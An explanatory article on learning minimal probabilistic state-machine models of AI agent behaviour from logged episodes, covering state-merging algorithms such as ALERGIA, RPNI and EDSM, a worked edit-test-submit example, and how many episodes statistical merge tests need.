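# Learning a minimal state-machine model of an agent's behaviour from logged episodes, and how many episodes are needed

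## What is a state-machine model of an agent's behaviour?

A state-machine model of an agent's behaviour is a small directed graph that summarises how the agent tends to act. The model is always in one of a finite number of states. Each state has a probability for every possible next event, and the event that occurs determines the next state. The agents are usually AI systems that work on a task in a loop, choosing their own next step and calling tools such as a code executor or a web browser, but the same mathematics applies to robots, network protocols and anything else that leaves a record of discrete events. The methods for building such models come from grammatical inference, the part of computer science that learns grammars and automata from example strings.

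Such a model is useful in practice because agent logs are large. According to *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026), a log can contain prompts, the agent's responses and tool calls, tool outputs, and metadata such as timestamps and error codes. The paper describes reading every transcript in a large dataset as impractical. In the UK AI Security Institute's case study *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, researchers analysed 6,390 transcripts, many with the equivalent of dozens of pages of text. A single run can also be very long. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) examines one in which an agent had to write a machine-learning paper from a research brief. The run generated almost 13 million tokens (words or fragments of words) and deployed sub-agents 79 times.

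Evaluators often reduce all this to a pass rate, the share of attempts in which the agent solved the task. A pass rate is useful, but the institute concedes in *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* that it can hide important nuances on its own. A state machine keeps some of the order of events and is still small enough to draw. *ATLAS* (Lopez-Miguel, Bartocci and colleagues, 2026) explains the appeal with a single successful run. A reader can see that the agent succeeded and roughly how, but would need to look at many runs to tell whether the approach always works or which observations influenced the agent's decisions. The reader may also wonder why the agent ran a command it no longer needed, but the learned model in *ATLAS* showed only how often this happened.

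Hammerschmidt, Lin and colleagues (2016), in *Interpreting Finite Automata for Sequential Data*, name four properties that make automata readable. People can draw them as graphs, follow a computation through them one symbol at a time, generate new sequences from them, and rely on a large body of existing theory. They add that a model's interpretability depends on what the reader wants the model for.

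### Episodes, symbols, histories and futures

An episode is one complete logged run of the agent, written as a sequence of symbols. Each symbol stands for one logged event, which may be an action, an observation or a pair of them. The alphabet is the finite set of symbols. If we cut an episode at any point, the part before the cut is the history and the part after it is the future. A cut before the first symbol gives the empty history.

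Someone has to choose the set of symbols, called the alphabet, that will represent the events in a raw log. Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Automata from Agent Traces*, mostly use labels already in the log, such as the name of the function in a tool call, and obtain alphabets of 6 to 42 symbols on twelve public datasets. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues instead have a language model sort commands and their outputs into categories. Both methods discard detail, and no later step can distinguish two events that share a symbol.

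What is logged also affects which states can appear in the model. In *What am I doing?*, Berzan and Scheutz (2012) built a state diagram for a simulated robot from the log of function calls between its software components. For a task in which the robot carried objects between boxes, the diagram built from the log had two states, while the one a human observer drew from watching the robot had six.

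### The formal definition

The standard model in this field is the probabilistic deterministic automaton, or PDFA (the F is for "finite"). In the notation of Baumgartner and Verwer (2026), in *PAC learning PDFA from data streams*, it consists of:

- a finite alphabet Σ
- a finite set of states Q, with one start state q₀
- a transition function τ, where τ(q, a) is the state that follows state q after symbol a
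- a symbol probability λ(q, a), the probability that the next symbol in state q is a
- a stopping probability η(q), the probability that the episode ends in state q.

In every state the stopping probability and the symbol probabilities add up to one:

η(q) + Σₐ λ(q, a) = 1

The word "deterministic" describes the transitions. The agent's next move may be random, but once the symbol is known there is only one state to go to. An episode a₁a₂…aₙ therefore follows a single path q₀, q₁, …, qₙ through the machine, and its probability is a plain product:

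P(a₁a₂…aₙ) = λ(q₀, a₁) · λ(q₁, a₂) · … · λ(qₙ₋₁, aₙ) · η(qₙ)

The machine can also generate episodes, as *Probabilistic Finite-State Machines* (Vidal, Thollard and colleagues, 2005) describes. In each state, it either stops, with that state's stopping probability, or draws a symbol, outputs it and moves to the next state. The probabilities of all finite episodes sum to one if the machine can eventually stop from every state it can enter.

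Moore and Mealy machines, two older designs, separate a system's inputs from its outputs. A Moore machine attaches an output to each state, while a Mealy machine attaches one to each transition, so its output depends on both the state and the latest input. A PDFA treats observations and actions alike as symbols in one sequence, so it doesn't show how much of the learned structure belongs to the agent and how much to its surroundings.

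### An agent that edits, tests and submits

For example, a coding agent might have three possible events: editing the code, running the tests, and submitting its work, which ends the episode. The agent never submits code it has not tested at least once. Two states are enough to describe this behaviour.

| State | Edit | Test | Submit (episode ends) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: never tested | 0.6, stay in 0 | 0.4, go to 1 | 0 |
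| 1: tested at least once | 0.5, stay in 1 | 0.2, stay in 1 | 0.3 |

In the formal notation the alphabet is {edit, test}, and the submit column holds the stopping probabilities η(0) = 0 and η(1) = 0.3. Take the episode edit, edit, test, edit, submit. The first two edits and the test happen in state 0, the last edit and the submission in state 1, so the probability is

0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.0216

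or about one episode in 46.

The latest event determines the state if it is a test, but not if it is an edit. The history "edit" leads to state 0, where the agent cannot submit, whereas the history "test, edit" leads to state 1, where it submits with probability 0.3.

The agent makes on average 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 edits before its first test and 0.5/0.3 ≈ 1.67 edits after it, so 9 in every 19 edits happen in state 0 and 10 in state 1. A model that keeps only the last symbol averages over the two states and gives submission after an edit a probability of 10/19 × 0.3 ≈ 0.16. About 21% of the episodes generated from that model end in a submission without any test, which the real agent never does. A longer window does not fix the problem. For example, fifty edits in a row and a test followed by fifty edits have the same last fifty symbols but lead to different states.

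Cho and colleagues join all histories that end in the same activity, which gives one state per symbol plus a start state. For the agent above, that means three states where two would be enough, and the state for "edit" still mixes tested with untested code. They write that they recover the automaton of which activity directly follows which, not the automaton that generated the data. Using only the last activity may lose little information on some logs. In their datasets, knowing the previous symbol removes 51 to 68% of the entropy (a measure of uncertainty) of the next one. Some of the remaining entropy will be chance, and some may depend on earlier events, as it does for this agent.

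### Equivalent histories

A better rule has to look at what comes after a history. Two histories u and v are equivalent when every possible future w has the same probability after both:

P(w | u) = P(w | v) for every future w

Denis and Esposito, in *Rational stochastic languages*, call the distribution of futures after a history the residual of that history. To compute the probability of a future w after a history u, they divide the probability of the whole episode uw by the total probability of all episodes that begin with u. Two histories are equivalent if they have the same residual. For the coding agent, the future "edit, submit" has probability 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 after the history "test", and also after "edit, test, test, edit". After "edit", its probability is zero. Grouping all histories by residual gives two classes, those without a test and those with at least one, which are the two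 states in the table.

*Congruence-based Learning of Probabilistic Deterministic Finite Automata* (Carrasco, Mayr and Yovine, 2024) uses next-symbol probabilities instead. In the strict version of its definition, two histories are equivalent if the next-symbol probabilities agree after both, and still agree after any common continuation is appended. For histories that can actually occur, this is the same as comparing the probabilities of whole futures, because the probability of a future is the product of the next-symbol probabilities along it. The condition on continuations is necessary because histories with the same next symbol can still differ later. For example, an agent might always write a note after a test, then submit if the test passed and edit if it failed. The next symbol is the same after "pass" and "fail", but the two histories are not equivalent because the agent acts differently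 after the note.

Using such classes as states comes from the Myhill–Nerode theorem about ordinary automata, which accept or reject strings without using probabilities. Two strings are equivalent if, whatever continuation is added to both, the automaton accepts both or rejects both. *Query Learning of Advice and Nominal Automata* (2024) gives a version of the theorem in which a set of strings has a finite automaton exactly when there are finitely many classes, and the smallest such automaton has one state per class. The argument below uses probabilities instead of acceptance and rejection.

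Suppose histories u and v are equivalent, and the same symbol a follows both. Then ua and va are also equivalent, because whatever can happen after ua is the rest of a future of u that begins with a. The class of a history and the next symbol therefore determine the next class, which defines the transition function. Histories in the same class also have the same next-symbol and stopping probabilities. So if we make each class a state and start in the class of the empty history, we get a PDFA that gives every episode its true probability.

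A correct PDFA needs at least one state for each class of equivalent histories. If two histories lead to the same state, the PDFA gives them the same distribution over futures, so histories that are not equivalent must lead to different states. Carrasco and colleagues prove a more general form of this result. The PDFA with exactly one state per class is minimal, and it is unique apart from the names of its states.

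### When there is no small machine

This construction gives a finite machine only if the number of classes is finite, and Denis and Esposito give a simple example where it is infinite. Two processes emit the same symbol until they stop, one with probability 1/2 of stopping at each step and the other with probability 3/4. A fair coin toss at the start chooses between them, and the result is not recorded. Each further symbol is evidence for the process that stops less often, so the probability of stopping falls from 0.625 at the start to 0.583 after one symbol and 0.55 after two, approaching 0.5 without reaching it. No two histories are equivalent, so no finite PDFA reproduces the distribution exactly. A log that pools episodes from two agents without labelling them can have this form, even if each agent alone needs only one state.

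Non-deterministic automata, in which a symbol can lead to several states, can model the coin toss, as can hidden Markov models, a related family in which the states are not observable. Vidal and colleagues still see good reasons to prefer deterministic automata where they apply, because each sequence follows only one path and a minimal machine exists, which makes it tractable to check whether two machines describe the same behaviour.

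We cannot avoid infinitely many classes just by joining histories whose futures are close, because closeness does not divide histories into classes. Suppose we treat two histories as alike when their probabilities of submitting differ by at most 0.1. Histories with probabilities 0.30 and 0.38 are then alike, and so are those with 0.38 and 0.46, but those with 0.30 and 0.46 are not, so the middle history could go with either neighbour. Carrasco and colleagues instead cut the range of probabilities into fixed intervals and treat values in the same interval as equal. This gives unique classes, but it separates nearly identical values that lie on either side of a boundary.

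### Learning from a log and learning by queries

In learning by queries, the learner can interact with the agent. In the algorithm of Carrasco and colleagues, it can ask for the next-symbol probabilities after any history. It can also ask whether a proposed machine is correct, and it receives a counterexample if not. A learner with a fixed log can do neither. It has only the episodes that the logging policy (the behaviour that produced them) generated, so it must estimate probabilities from counts, usually while merging histories that appear equivalent. Carrasco and Oncina (1999), in *Learning deterministic regular grammars from stochastic samples in polynomial time*, proposed algorithms that can identify the structure of the minimal machine from samples alone.

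## How does state merging build a machine from logged episodes?

State merging starts with a machine that reproduces the log exactly, then shrinks it. The starting machine is a tree with a separate state for every history in the log, so it is far too large and can produce only the logged episodes. The algorithm joins pairs of states with similar futures, one pair at a time, until no acceptable pair is left. Merging also makes the machine generalise. Hammerschmidt and colleagues explain that merges can create loops, which allow the machine to produce infinitely many sequences.

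### The prefix tree

The prefix tree has one node for every history seen in the log, with the empty history at the root. Each node records how many episodes passed through it and how many ended there. Two episodes share a path as long as their events match.

This example uses an invented log of 20 episodes from the edit-test-submit agent. E stands for an edit and T for a test, and every episode ends with a submission.

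| Edits before the first test | Episodes |
|---|---|
| 0 | T, T, TE, TEE, TEET, TET, TT, TTE |
| 1 | ET, ET, ETE, ETEEE, ETTEE |
| 2 | EET, EETE, EETETE |
| 3 | EEET, EEETEE |
| 4 | EEEETTT, EEEETEEEE |

The prefix tree of this log has 33 nodes. Eighteen of them have a single visit, and only five have at least five visits:

| History | Visits | Edit next | Test next | Submit next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
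| (empty) | 20 | 12 | 8 | 0 |
| E | 12 | 7 | 5 | 0 |
| T | 8 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| EE | 7 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| ET | 5 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

### The red-blue procedure

Trying every pair of nodes would be slow, so most implementations use the red-blue framework to limit the choice. Red nodes are states of the final machine. Blue nodes are the non-red children of red nodes, and only they are candidates for the next decision. Each blue node either merges with a red state or, if it is compatible with none of them, becomes a new red state. Baumgartner and Verwer's version promotes the most-visited blue node when no merge is possible. The pseudocode below always handles the most-visited blue node first, which is an option in several tools.

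```
build the prefix tree with counts
colour the root red and its children blue

while there is a blue node:
    b = the blue node with the most visits
    for each red state r:
        try merge(r, b), note the result and its score, undo it
    if any trial succeeded:
        carry out the merge with the highest score
    else:
        colour b red
    colour all non-red children of red states blue

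divide the counts in each state by its number of visits

merge(r, b):
    if the test finds r and b incompatible: fail
    redirect the transition into b so that it leads to r
    add the counts of b to those of r
    for each symbol a that follows b:
        if a also follows r:
            merge(successor of r on a, successor of b on a)
        else:
            attach the successor of b on a to r
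    fail if any of these merges failed
```

The loop at the end of the merge routine keeps the machine deterministic. If r and b both have a successor on the same symbol, the merged state would have two successors on that symbol, so those must merge as well. The same rule then applies to their successors, and so on.

### The example, step by step

For this example, suppose we call two nodes compatible if their shares of edits, tests and submissions each differ by at most 0.2, and skip the comparison when either node has fewer than five visits.

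At the start, the root is red and its children E and T are blue. E has more visits, so the algorithm considers it first. The agent edits in 60% of cases after the empty history and in 58% after E, and it never submits after either, so the root and E are compatible.

This merge forces many others. An edit now leads from the start state back to itself, because E is now part of it. An edit also leads from E to EE, so EE has to join the start state too, followed by EEE and EEEE. Similarly, a test leads from the start state to T and from E to ET, so T and ET have to merge, and EET, EEET and EEEET join them. The nodes below them merge in the same way. The rule checks each pair in turn, and a single failure would cancel the whole merge. No gap in these checks is larger than 0.15, so the merge goes ahead. The algorithm chose one merge and 19 others followed from it, reducing the number of nodes from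 33 to 13.

The only blue node is now the one reached by the first test. Every episode contains a first test, so the node has 20 visits, followed by 10 edits, 4 tests and 6 submissions. Its share of submissions is 0.30, compared with zero in the start state. That gap is too large to merge the two, so the node becomes red. We can label the start state 0 and the new red state 1.

State 1 has two blue children. The one reached by an edit has 10 visits, with 5 edits, 2 tests and 3 submissions to follow. These are exactly the shares of state 1, so it merges there and forces six more merges. The child reached by a test has collected 7 visits by this point, 3 of which end in a submission. State 1 has 13 submissions in 38 visits, so the two are compatible and merge too. There are no blue nodes left, and the machine has two states:

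| State | Visits | Edit | Test | Submit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45 | 25 (0.56), stay in 0 | 20 (0.44), go to 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 50 | 22 (0.44), stay in 1 | 8 (0.16), stay in 1 | 20 (0.40) |

The learned machine's transitions match those of the true machine, but its probabilities are less accurate. The probability of submitting from state 1 is 0.40 in the learned machine and 0.30 in the real agent.

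The procedure needed three chosen merges, the maximum possible. A finished machine with n states and an alphabet of a symbols has at most na transitions. Each transition once led to a blue node, which either became red or merged with a red state. The algorithm turns n − 1 blue nodes red, so it chooses at most na − (n − 1) = n(a − 1) + 1 merges. Lang, Pearlmutter and Price (1998), in *Results of the Abbadingo One DFA Learning Competition*, prove this bound for all red-blue algorithms.

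The rule in the example is very lenient for such a small log, and a proper statistical test would need more evidence to separate the two states. Verwer and Hammerschmidt (2025) encountered this problem in *FlexFringe* with a different set of 20 traces. Their software returned a single state at its default setting, and they had to raise the test's parameter from 0.01 to 0.95 to get the correct three-state machine.

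### What allows a merge, and which merge comes first

The best-known state-merging algorithms differ mainly in the test and in the order of merges.

| Algorithm | Data | Allows a merge if | Merges first |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-tails | episodes | both nodes have the same futures up to length k | varies between versions |
| RPNI | accepted and rejected strings | no accepted string ends in the same state as a rejected one | the pair nearest the root |
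| EDSM | accepted and rejected strings | as for RPNI | the pair with the most evidence |
| ALERGIA | episodes with counts | the frequencies of next events do not differ significantly | the pair nearest the root |

The k-tails algorithm dates from 1972 and is still common in software engineering. It compares nodes by which futures have followed them, ignoring how often each occurred, which makes it simple but sensitive to rare histories. With k = 1, two nodes match if the same set of events has followed both. The 33 nodes in the example then fall into seven groups, although the agent has two states. Both visits to EEEE continued with a test, so k-tails wrongly separates it from EEE, after which the agent also edited. One visit to EEEET continued with an edit and the other with a test, so this node matches the root, even though the agent has tested the code at EEEET and not at the root. A larger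 k would reveal more differences, but many of them would be accidents of a small log. *Size and Accuracy in Model Inference* (Busany, Maoz and Yulazari, 2019) notes that larger models are generally more accurate but harder to present and understand. It replaces the single k with several parameters to give the user finer control over this trade-off.

RPNI (Regular Positive and Negative Inference) learns an automaton that accepts some strings and rejects others. Soubki and Heinz (2023), in *Benchmarking State-Merging Algorithms for Learning Regular Languages*, give a small example with the accepted strings aa and b and the rejected string ba. The nodes for a and b don't conflict themselves, since nothing in the data rejects a. But both have a successor on the symbol a, so merging them would also merge the nodes for aa and ba. One of those is accepting and the other rejecting, so RPNI doesn't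 make the merge. When there is no such conflict, it makes the merge however weak the evidence is. According to *Passive Learning of Regular Data Languages in Polynomial Time and Data*, RPNI always returns an automaton consistent with its examples in polynomial time, and returns the exact one if the examples are informative enough.

When data is sparse, two states may show no conflict only because there are few labels to compare. Evidence-driven state merging (EDSM) therefore scores each possible merge, giving one point for every label that is compared with another and agrees. Rodney Price devised EDSM for Abbadingo One, a competition to learn random automata from labelled strings.

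Lang and colleagues estimate how much evidence is needed to trust the merges. A machine with 64 states and two symbols takes at most 65 merges. If each comparison has an even chance of exposing a wrong merge, a wrong merge survives ten comparisons with probability 1/1024. Requiring ten comparisons for every merge then gives 93% confidence that all 65 are correct. For the three competition problems of this size, the best first merges had scores of 19, 13 and 5. The method worked on the first two problems and failed on the third, as expected from the calculation.

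The order of merging and promoting also matters. In one set of 100 random problems, EDSM had a median error rate of 0.004 when it promoted every unmergeable blue node before merging anything, and 0.39, not much better than guessing, when it merged first. Lang and colleagues explain that early promotions create more candidate merges, which makes a high-scoring one more likely. The red-blue framework itself limits the candidates, so it solves fewer problems. On 1,000 harder problems, the red-blue version of EDSM solved 311, while a slower version that could merge almost any pair of nodes solved 379.

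ALERGIA is the only one of the four that uses frequencies. Carrasco and Oncina designed it for probabilistic automata. It works like the example above, but replaces the fixed gap of 0.2 with a statistical bound that allows larger differences when nodes have few visits. The original algorithm works outwards from the root and makes the first compatible merge it finds.

### Why logs need counts

RPNI and EDSM need rejected strings to rule out merges, but a log has none because it records only what the agent did. Verwer and Hammerschmidt point out that software logs have the same limitation. Suppose we give RPNI the 20 example episodes as accepted strings. No merge can cause a conflict, so it merges E with the root, then T with the root, and ends with a single state that accepts every sequence of edits and tests, including the empty sequence, in which the agent submits at once. EDSM's score can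 rank the merges, but without a rejected string EDSM never rules one out either.

If we instead label every sequence missing from the log as rejected, we block correct merges. For example, the agent produces the episode ETT about once in 70 runs, and this log does not contain it. If we count ETT as rejected, T and ET cannot merge, because TT is in the log and ETT is not. More data does not solve the underlying problem, because any finite set of accepted strings fits both an automaton that accepts only those strings and others that accept infinitely many more. No algorithm can learn every regular language (each a set of strings that some finite automaton accepts) from accepted strings alone.

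Another option is to treat the agent's actions as outputs for the machine to predict. RPNI can learn such machines, but only if the same history and input always produce the same output. *Extending AALpy with Passive Learning* (von Berg and Aichernig, 2025) gives the example of a faulty car alarm that fails to register a closing door 10% of the time. The alarm's traces contradict one another, so RPNI fails. An agent that sometimes edits and sometimes tests after the same history causes the same problem.

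Counts provide the missing negative evidence. In the example, the agent submits on none of its 45 visits to state 0 and on 20 of its 50 visits to state 1. No single episode rules out a submission in state 0, but the difference in counts makes it unlikely that the two states behave alike.

This argument assumes that the agent decided when to stop. Verwer and Hammerschmidt recommend leaving out the stopping probabilities when data collection determines where a sequence ends. For agents, this would apply to episodes cut off by a time or token limit. If a log contains both these episodes and ones that end in a real submission, we can record submission as an ordinary symbol to distinguish the two kinds of ending.

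### FlexFringe and AALpy

Because the algorithms have so much in common, current libraries implement the red-blue procedure once and let the user supply the rest. In FlexFringe, a C++ program from Delft University of Technology, a single source file holds the test that allows a merge and the score that ranks it. The program includes ALERGIA and several alternatives, one of which accepts a merge if it reduces the machine's complexity more than its fit to the data. That method adds about 20 lines of code to what the other methods provide. FlexFringe also has settings for the order of merges, the depth k to which the test compares futures, and the number of visits a node needs before it can be a candidate.

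Another setting forbids merging two states if different symbols lead to them. If the merge test is so weak that it allows every other merge, the result is a machine with one state per latest symbol. For the edit-test-submit agent, this is the three-state model that mixes tested with untested code. The same program can therefore return the right machine or the wrong one, depending on its settings.

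AALpy, a Python library from Graz University of Technology, began as a tool for learning by queries and gained a general version of state merging in 2025. The user can supply one function to compare a pair of states and another to score a merge. RPNI needs neither function because the library can enforce determinism itself, and EDSM needs only a few lines of code for the scoring function. Unlike FlexFringe, AALpy separates inputs from outputs without extra work, which suits logs in which observations and actions alternate.

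The comparison function can also include what the user knows about the system. For the car alarm, von Berg and Aichernig allow two states to merge only if the car's lock status and door position are the same in both. For a coding agent, we could similarly forbid merging histories that include a test with histories that don't. The learned machine would then keep these histories separate because of our rule, so the separation would no longer be evidence that the agent distinguishes between them.

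### Running time

The running time depends mainly on P, the number of nodes in the prefix tree, and H, the number of states in the final machine. Lang and colleagues give an upper bound proportional to PH³ for red-blue EDSM. A trial merge visits at most P nodes, each round scores up to about H² pairs of red and blue nodes, and the number of rounds grows in proportion to H. An older algorithm that does not score its merges has a bound of PH². FlexFringe saves time by considering only the largest blue node in each round, as in the pseudocode above. It also records merges as pointers between nodes, so it can undo a trial merge by resetting the pointers and counts.

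A prefix tree has at most one node per logged event, plus the root, so 1,000 episodes of 50 events give no more than 50,001 nodes. Current software can handle logs of this size. FlexFringe learned from 4,855 traces of a distributed file system in less than a second, and from all 48 training sets of PAutomaC, a competition for learning probabilistic automata, in 20 minutes on one processor thread. AALpy has learned automata with well over a thousand states from several hundred thousand traces in a few minutes, although its version of RPNI is about seven times slower than the one in the Java library LearnLib.

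Larger studies can still take a lot of computing time. Soubki and Heinz used FlexFringe to learn 1,140 languages from up to 100,000 strings each. They completed all 13,680 planned measurements for RPNI and for EDSM, but only 11,136 for ALERGIA because it took too long.

### How an early wrong merge spreads

The procedure is greedy and never revisits a merge, although Baumgartner and Verwer's version for data streams can undo earlier ones. Each merge adds counts to a state and fixes transitions, and all later tests depend on both. Lang and colleagues describe a snowball effect in which correct merges make the next decision easier and wrong ones make further errors more likely.

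Suppose the algorithm in the example had started by merging T with the root. The start state would then have 3 submissions in 30 visits. The merge would also force TE and TTE to join E, giving that node 2 submissions in 17 visits. The machine would allow the agent to submit untested code, and no later step would remove those submissions.

The root and E represent the same state, and their shares are still similar after the error. But merging them would now force ET into the start state too, because a test leads from the start state back to itself. Half of the visits to ET end in a submission, far more than in the start state, so the algorithm would reject the merge and make E a red state. ET would later become a third red state, since it is compatible with neither the start state nor E. The false merge has therefore caused a false split, and the final machine is wrong and larger than it should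 be.

*Human in the Loop* (Hammerschmidt, State and Verwer, 2017) shows a similar failure with 1,000 sequences from a known machine. The algorithm made 39 merges, two of which had a score of zero, meaning that there was no evidence against the merge but hardly any for it. The resulting machine allowed far too much behaviour. With a minimum score of 10 for each merge, the algorithm recovered the original machine.

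Other remedies also aim to get the first decisions right. FlexFringe usually starts with the most frequent nodes, where the test has the most data, and can leave out rare nodes until other merges have added to their counts. It can also try several sequences of merges and keep the machine that best balances size against fit. In the Abbadingo competition, plain EDSM failed on the problems with the least data. Hugues Juillé, the other winner, solved the smallest of them by searching over EDSM's first few merges.

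## How does a statistical test decide that two histories are equivalent?

Two histories are equivalent if every future has the same probability after both, but a log contains only frequencies, which vary by chance. If an agent edits with probability 0.6 after each of two histories, the log might show 57% edits after one and 66% after the other. A statistical test sets a limit on how large a difference chance could plausibly produce. The learning algorithm keeps two histories separate if their frequencies differ by more than this limit, and otherwise may merge them.

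The test can keep two equivalent histories apart (a false split) or join two histories that differ (a false merge). With a fixed log, changing the limit to make one error rarer makes the other more common.

### The ALERGIA test

Carrasco and Oncina built ALERGIA's test on an inequality that Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963. Suppose a log contains n visits to a history, and the agent submits after f of them. If the visits are independent and the true probability of submitting is p, then for any margin ε

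P(|f/n − p| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²)

The user picks a small number α. Setting the right-hand side equal to α and solving for the margin gives

ε = √(½ ln(2/α)) · 1/√n

So the observed frequency lies within this margin of the true probability, except in a share of logs no larger than α.

Now take two histories with n₁ and n₂ visits. If they are equivalent, both frequencies estimate the same p. When each is within its own margin of p, the two cannot differ by more than the sum of the margins. ALERGIA therefore keeps two histories apart if, for some next symbol or for stopping,

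|f₁/n₁ − f₂/n₂| > √(½ ln(2/α)) · (1/√n₁ + 1/√n₂)

The test can wrongly split two equivalent histories only if at least one of the two frequencies falls outside its margin. Each does so with probability at most α, so the probability of a false split is at most 2α per comparison. *Stochastic Inference of Regular Tree Languages* (Carrasco, Oncina and Calera-Rubio, 2001) gives nearly the same bound, stated as a probability above (1 − α)² that the test is right. This bound applies only to equivalent histories, and the formula gives no guarantee for histories that differ until there are enough visits.

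The bound of 2α is also very loose. Applying Hoeffding's inequality directly to the difference between the two frequencies gives a bound of α²/2 when the counts are equal. At α = 0.05, this lowers the bound from 10% to 0.125%. The test therefore splits histories much less readily than the value of α implies, and so misses more real differences.

### Comparing "edit" with "test"

The histories "edit" and "test" lead to different states of the edit-test-submit agent. Their next-action probabilities differ most for submission, which has probability 0 after "edit" and 0.3 after "test". About 60% of episodes begin with an edit and 40% with a test. At α = 0.05, the factor √(½ ln(2/α)) is 1.36.

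| Episodes | Visits to "edit" | Visits to "test" | Threshold | Result for a gap of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60 | 40 | 0.39 | merge (wrong) |
| 170 | 102 | 68 | 0.30 | borderline |
| 1,000 | 600 | 400 | 0.12 | keep apart (right) |

In a typical log of 100 episodes, the agent submits in none of its 60 visits to "edit" and 12 of its 40 visits to "test", and ALERGIA still allows the merge. It would reject the merge only if the agent submitted in at least 16 of those 40 visits, which happens in about one log in nine. With 1,000 episodes, the difference in submission rates is far above the threshold, and the difference in how often the agent tests (0.4 against 0.2) would be enough by itself to prevent the merge.

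With 170 episodes, the expected gap only just reaches the threshold, so the test detects it about half the time. Detecting it 95% of the time takes roughly 290 episodes.

These figures use the counts of two single nodes in the prefix tree. During merging, earlier correct merges can add to those counts. Once all histories without a test have joined the start state, that state averages 2.5 visits per episode, and the node reached by the first test has one. The crossover then falls to about 55 episodes. But von Berg and Aichernig point out that testing merged states violates the statistical test's assumption of independent samples. IOALERGIA, a version of ALERGIA for systems with inputs and outputs, therefore takes its counts from the original prefix tree, where it needs about 137 episodes to separate the root from "test". Pooling reduces the episodes needed by more than half in this example,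 but loses the formal guarantee.

### Why small logs give small machines

When a test finds no difference between two histories, they may be equivalent, or there may be too few visits to reveal a difference. ALERGIA treats the histories as equivalent in both cases, and *Learning Markov Decision Processes for Model Checking* (2012), which uses the same kind of test, states explicitly that two nodes are compatible if there is no evidence against it. The parameter α limits only false splits. The chance of a false merge depends on the number of visits and how much the histories differ, and in a small log it can be close to one. Scarce data therefore tends to produce machines with too few states.

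When both histories have n visits, the threshold is √(2 ln(2/α)/n). It falls below a gap of μ when

n > 2 ln(2/α)/μ²

At α = 0.05, detecting a gap of 0.3 takes 82 visits to each history, and detecting a gap of 0.1 takes 738. Halving the gap quadruples the number of visits required. Lowering α from 0.05 to 0.0001 raises the 82 visits to only about 220, because the required number grows with the logarithm of 1/α.

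These are again crossover points, and a reliable answer takes more data. Baumgartner and Verwer bound the probability of falsely merging two states that each have at least a given number of visits. For a gap of 0.3 and α = 0.05, their bound is 18% at 200 visits and about 1% at 1,000. Using the bound requires knowing the smallest gap in advance, and nobody knows it for a real agent.

At very low counts the threshold exceeds 1, the largest possible difference between two frequencies. At α = 0.05 this happens whenever both histories have seven visits or fewer. Even if the agent always edited after one history and always submitted after the other, ALERGIA would allow the merge. Most nodes of a prefix tree are this rare. Verwer and Hammerschmidt observe that ALERGIA nearly always merges infrequent states, and they call such merges somewhat arbitrary.

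The invented log of 20 episodes has the same problem. After the first merges, the start state had no submissions in 45 visits and the node after the first test had 6 in 20, a difference of 0.30. ALERGIA's threshold for these counts is 0.51 at α = 0.05, so it would merge the two and return a single state. Raising α to 0.95, the value that Verwer and Hammerschmidt needed for their own 20 traces, lowers the threshold to 0.23 and keeps the states apart. But 2α, the bound on the probability of a false split, is then greater than one and gives no guarantee.

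Carrasco and colleagues saw the effect in an experiment with parse trees, which are nested rather than linear. They generated random trees from a grammar with nine rules and tried to recover the grammar from them. With small samples, the algorithm produced grammars that had too few rules and generalised too far. With more than 500 examples, it always found the correct grammar.

Rare symbols cause trouble as well as rare histories. A common remedy is to pool them, adding together the counts of all symbols that occur fewer than, say, five times in either state. Verwer and Hammerschmidt show how this can go wrong:

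| | a | b | c | d | e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 | 8 | 8 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| State 2 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 8 | 8 |

Every column contains a count below five, so all the symbols go into one pool. Each state then has 20 events in that pool, and the two look identical although their behaviour barely overlaps. FlexFringe instead makes two pools, one for the symbols rare in state 1 and one for those rare in state 2. State 1 then has pooled counts of 4 and 20, and state 2 has 20 and 4, so the difference remains visible.

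FlexFringe also uses the threshold to rank merges. For ALERGIA, it scores a merge by adding up how far each observed gap falls below the threshold, which is meant to reward merges that have passed many checks. However, rarely visited nodes have the highest thresholds, so a pair of nodes with one visit each adds far more to the score than a well-supported match. FlexFringe limits this effect by skipping the test when nodes have fewer than a minimum number of visits.

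### Which futures to compare

The same threshold works for any event whose frequency can be estimated from the log, so someone has to choose which events to compare. ALERGIA compares next symbols, first at the two nodes and then at all the successors that would have to merge as a result. It can therefore separate "pass" from "fail" for the agent that always writes a note after a test, even though the agent's behaviour differs only after the note.

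Baumgartner and Verwer compare longer futures directly. For each state, they count every sequence of up to k events that follows it and apply ALERGIA's threshold to each sequence. The number of sequences grows exponentially with k, and an alphabet of 40 symbols already has 64,000 sequences of length three. They therefore keep the counts in fixed-size tables, where different sequences can share a cell. This saves memory but can hide a difference between states. For example, three futures might have probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3 after one state, and 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 after another. If the last two futures share a cell, the cell probabilities are 0.5 and 0.5 for both states.

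Checking many steps ahead may not be necessary. In tests on the PAutomaC competition problems, ALERGIA's results stopped improving once it checked successors to a depth of three.

For proofs, it is convenient to have one number for the distance between two states. The prefix-L∞ distance compares the probabilities of all possible beginnings of the future and takes the largest difference:

d(q, r) = maxₓ |P(future begins with x | q) − P(future begins with x | r)|

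Here x can have any length, and the end of the episode counts as a symbol. The distance between the two states of the edit-test-submit agent is 0.3, because their probabilities of immediate submission differ by that amount. Longer beginnings have probabilities that differ by less. For example, "edit, submit" has probability 0 from one state and 0.15 from the other. A machine is μ-distinguishable if every two of its states are at least μ apart.

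Clark and Thollard (2004) define distinguishability with the L∞ distance, the largest difference in the probability of any single complete future. This can be much smaller than the prefix distance. Suppose two states differ by 0.3 in the probability of the next action, and a thousand equally likely continuations follow each action. Then no complete future differs in probability by more than 0.0003, while the prefix distance is 0.3. A theorem stated for the L∞ distance can therefore require far more data than the same theorem stated for the prefix distance.

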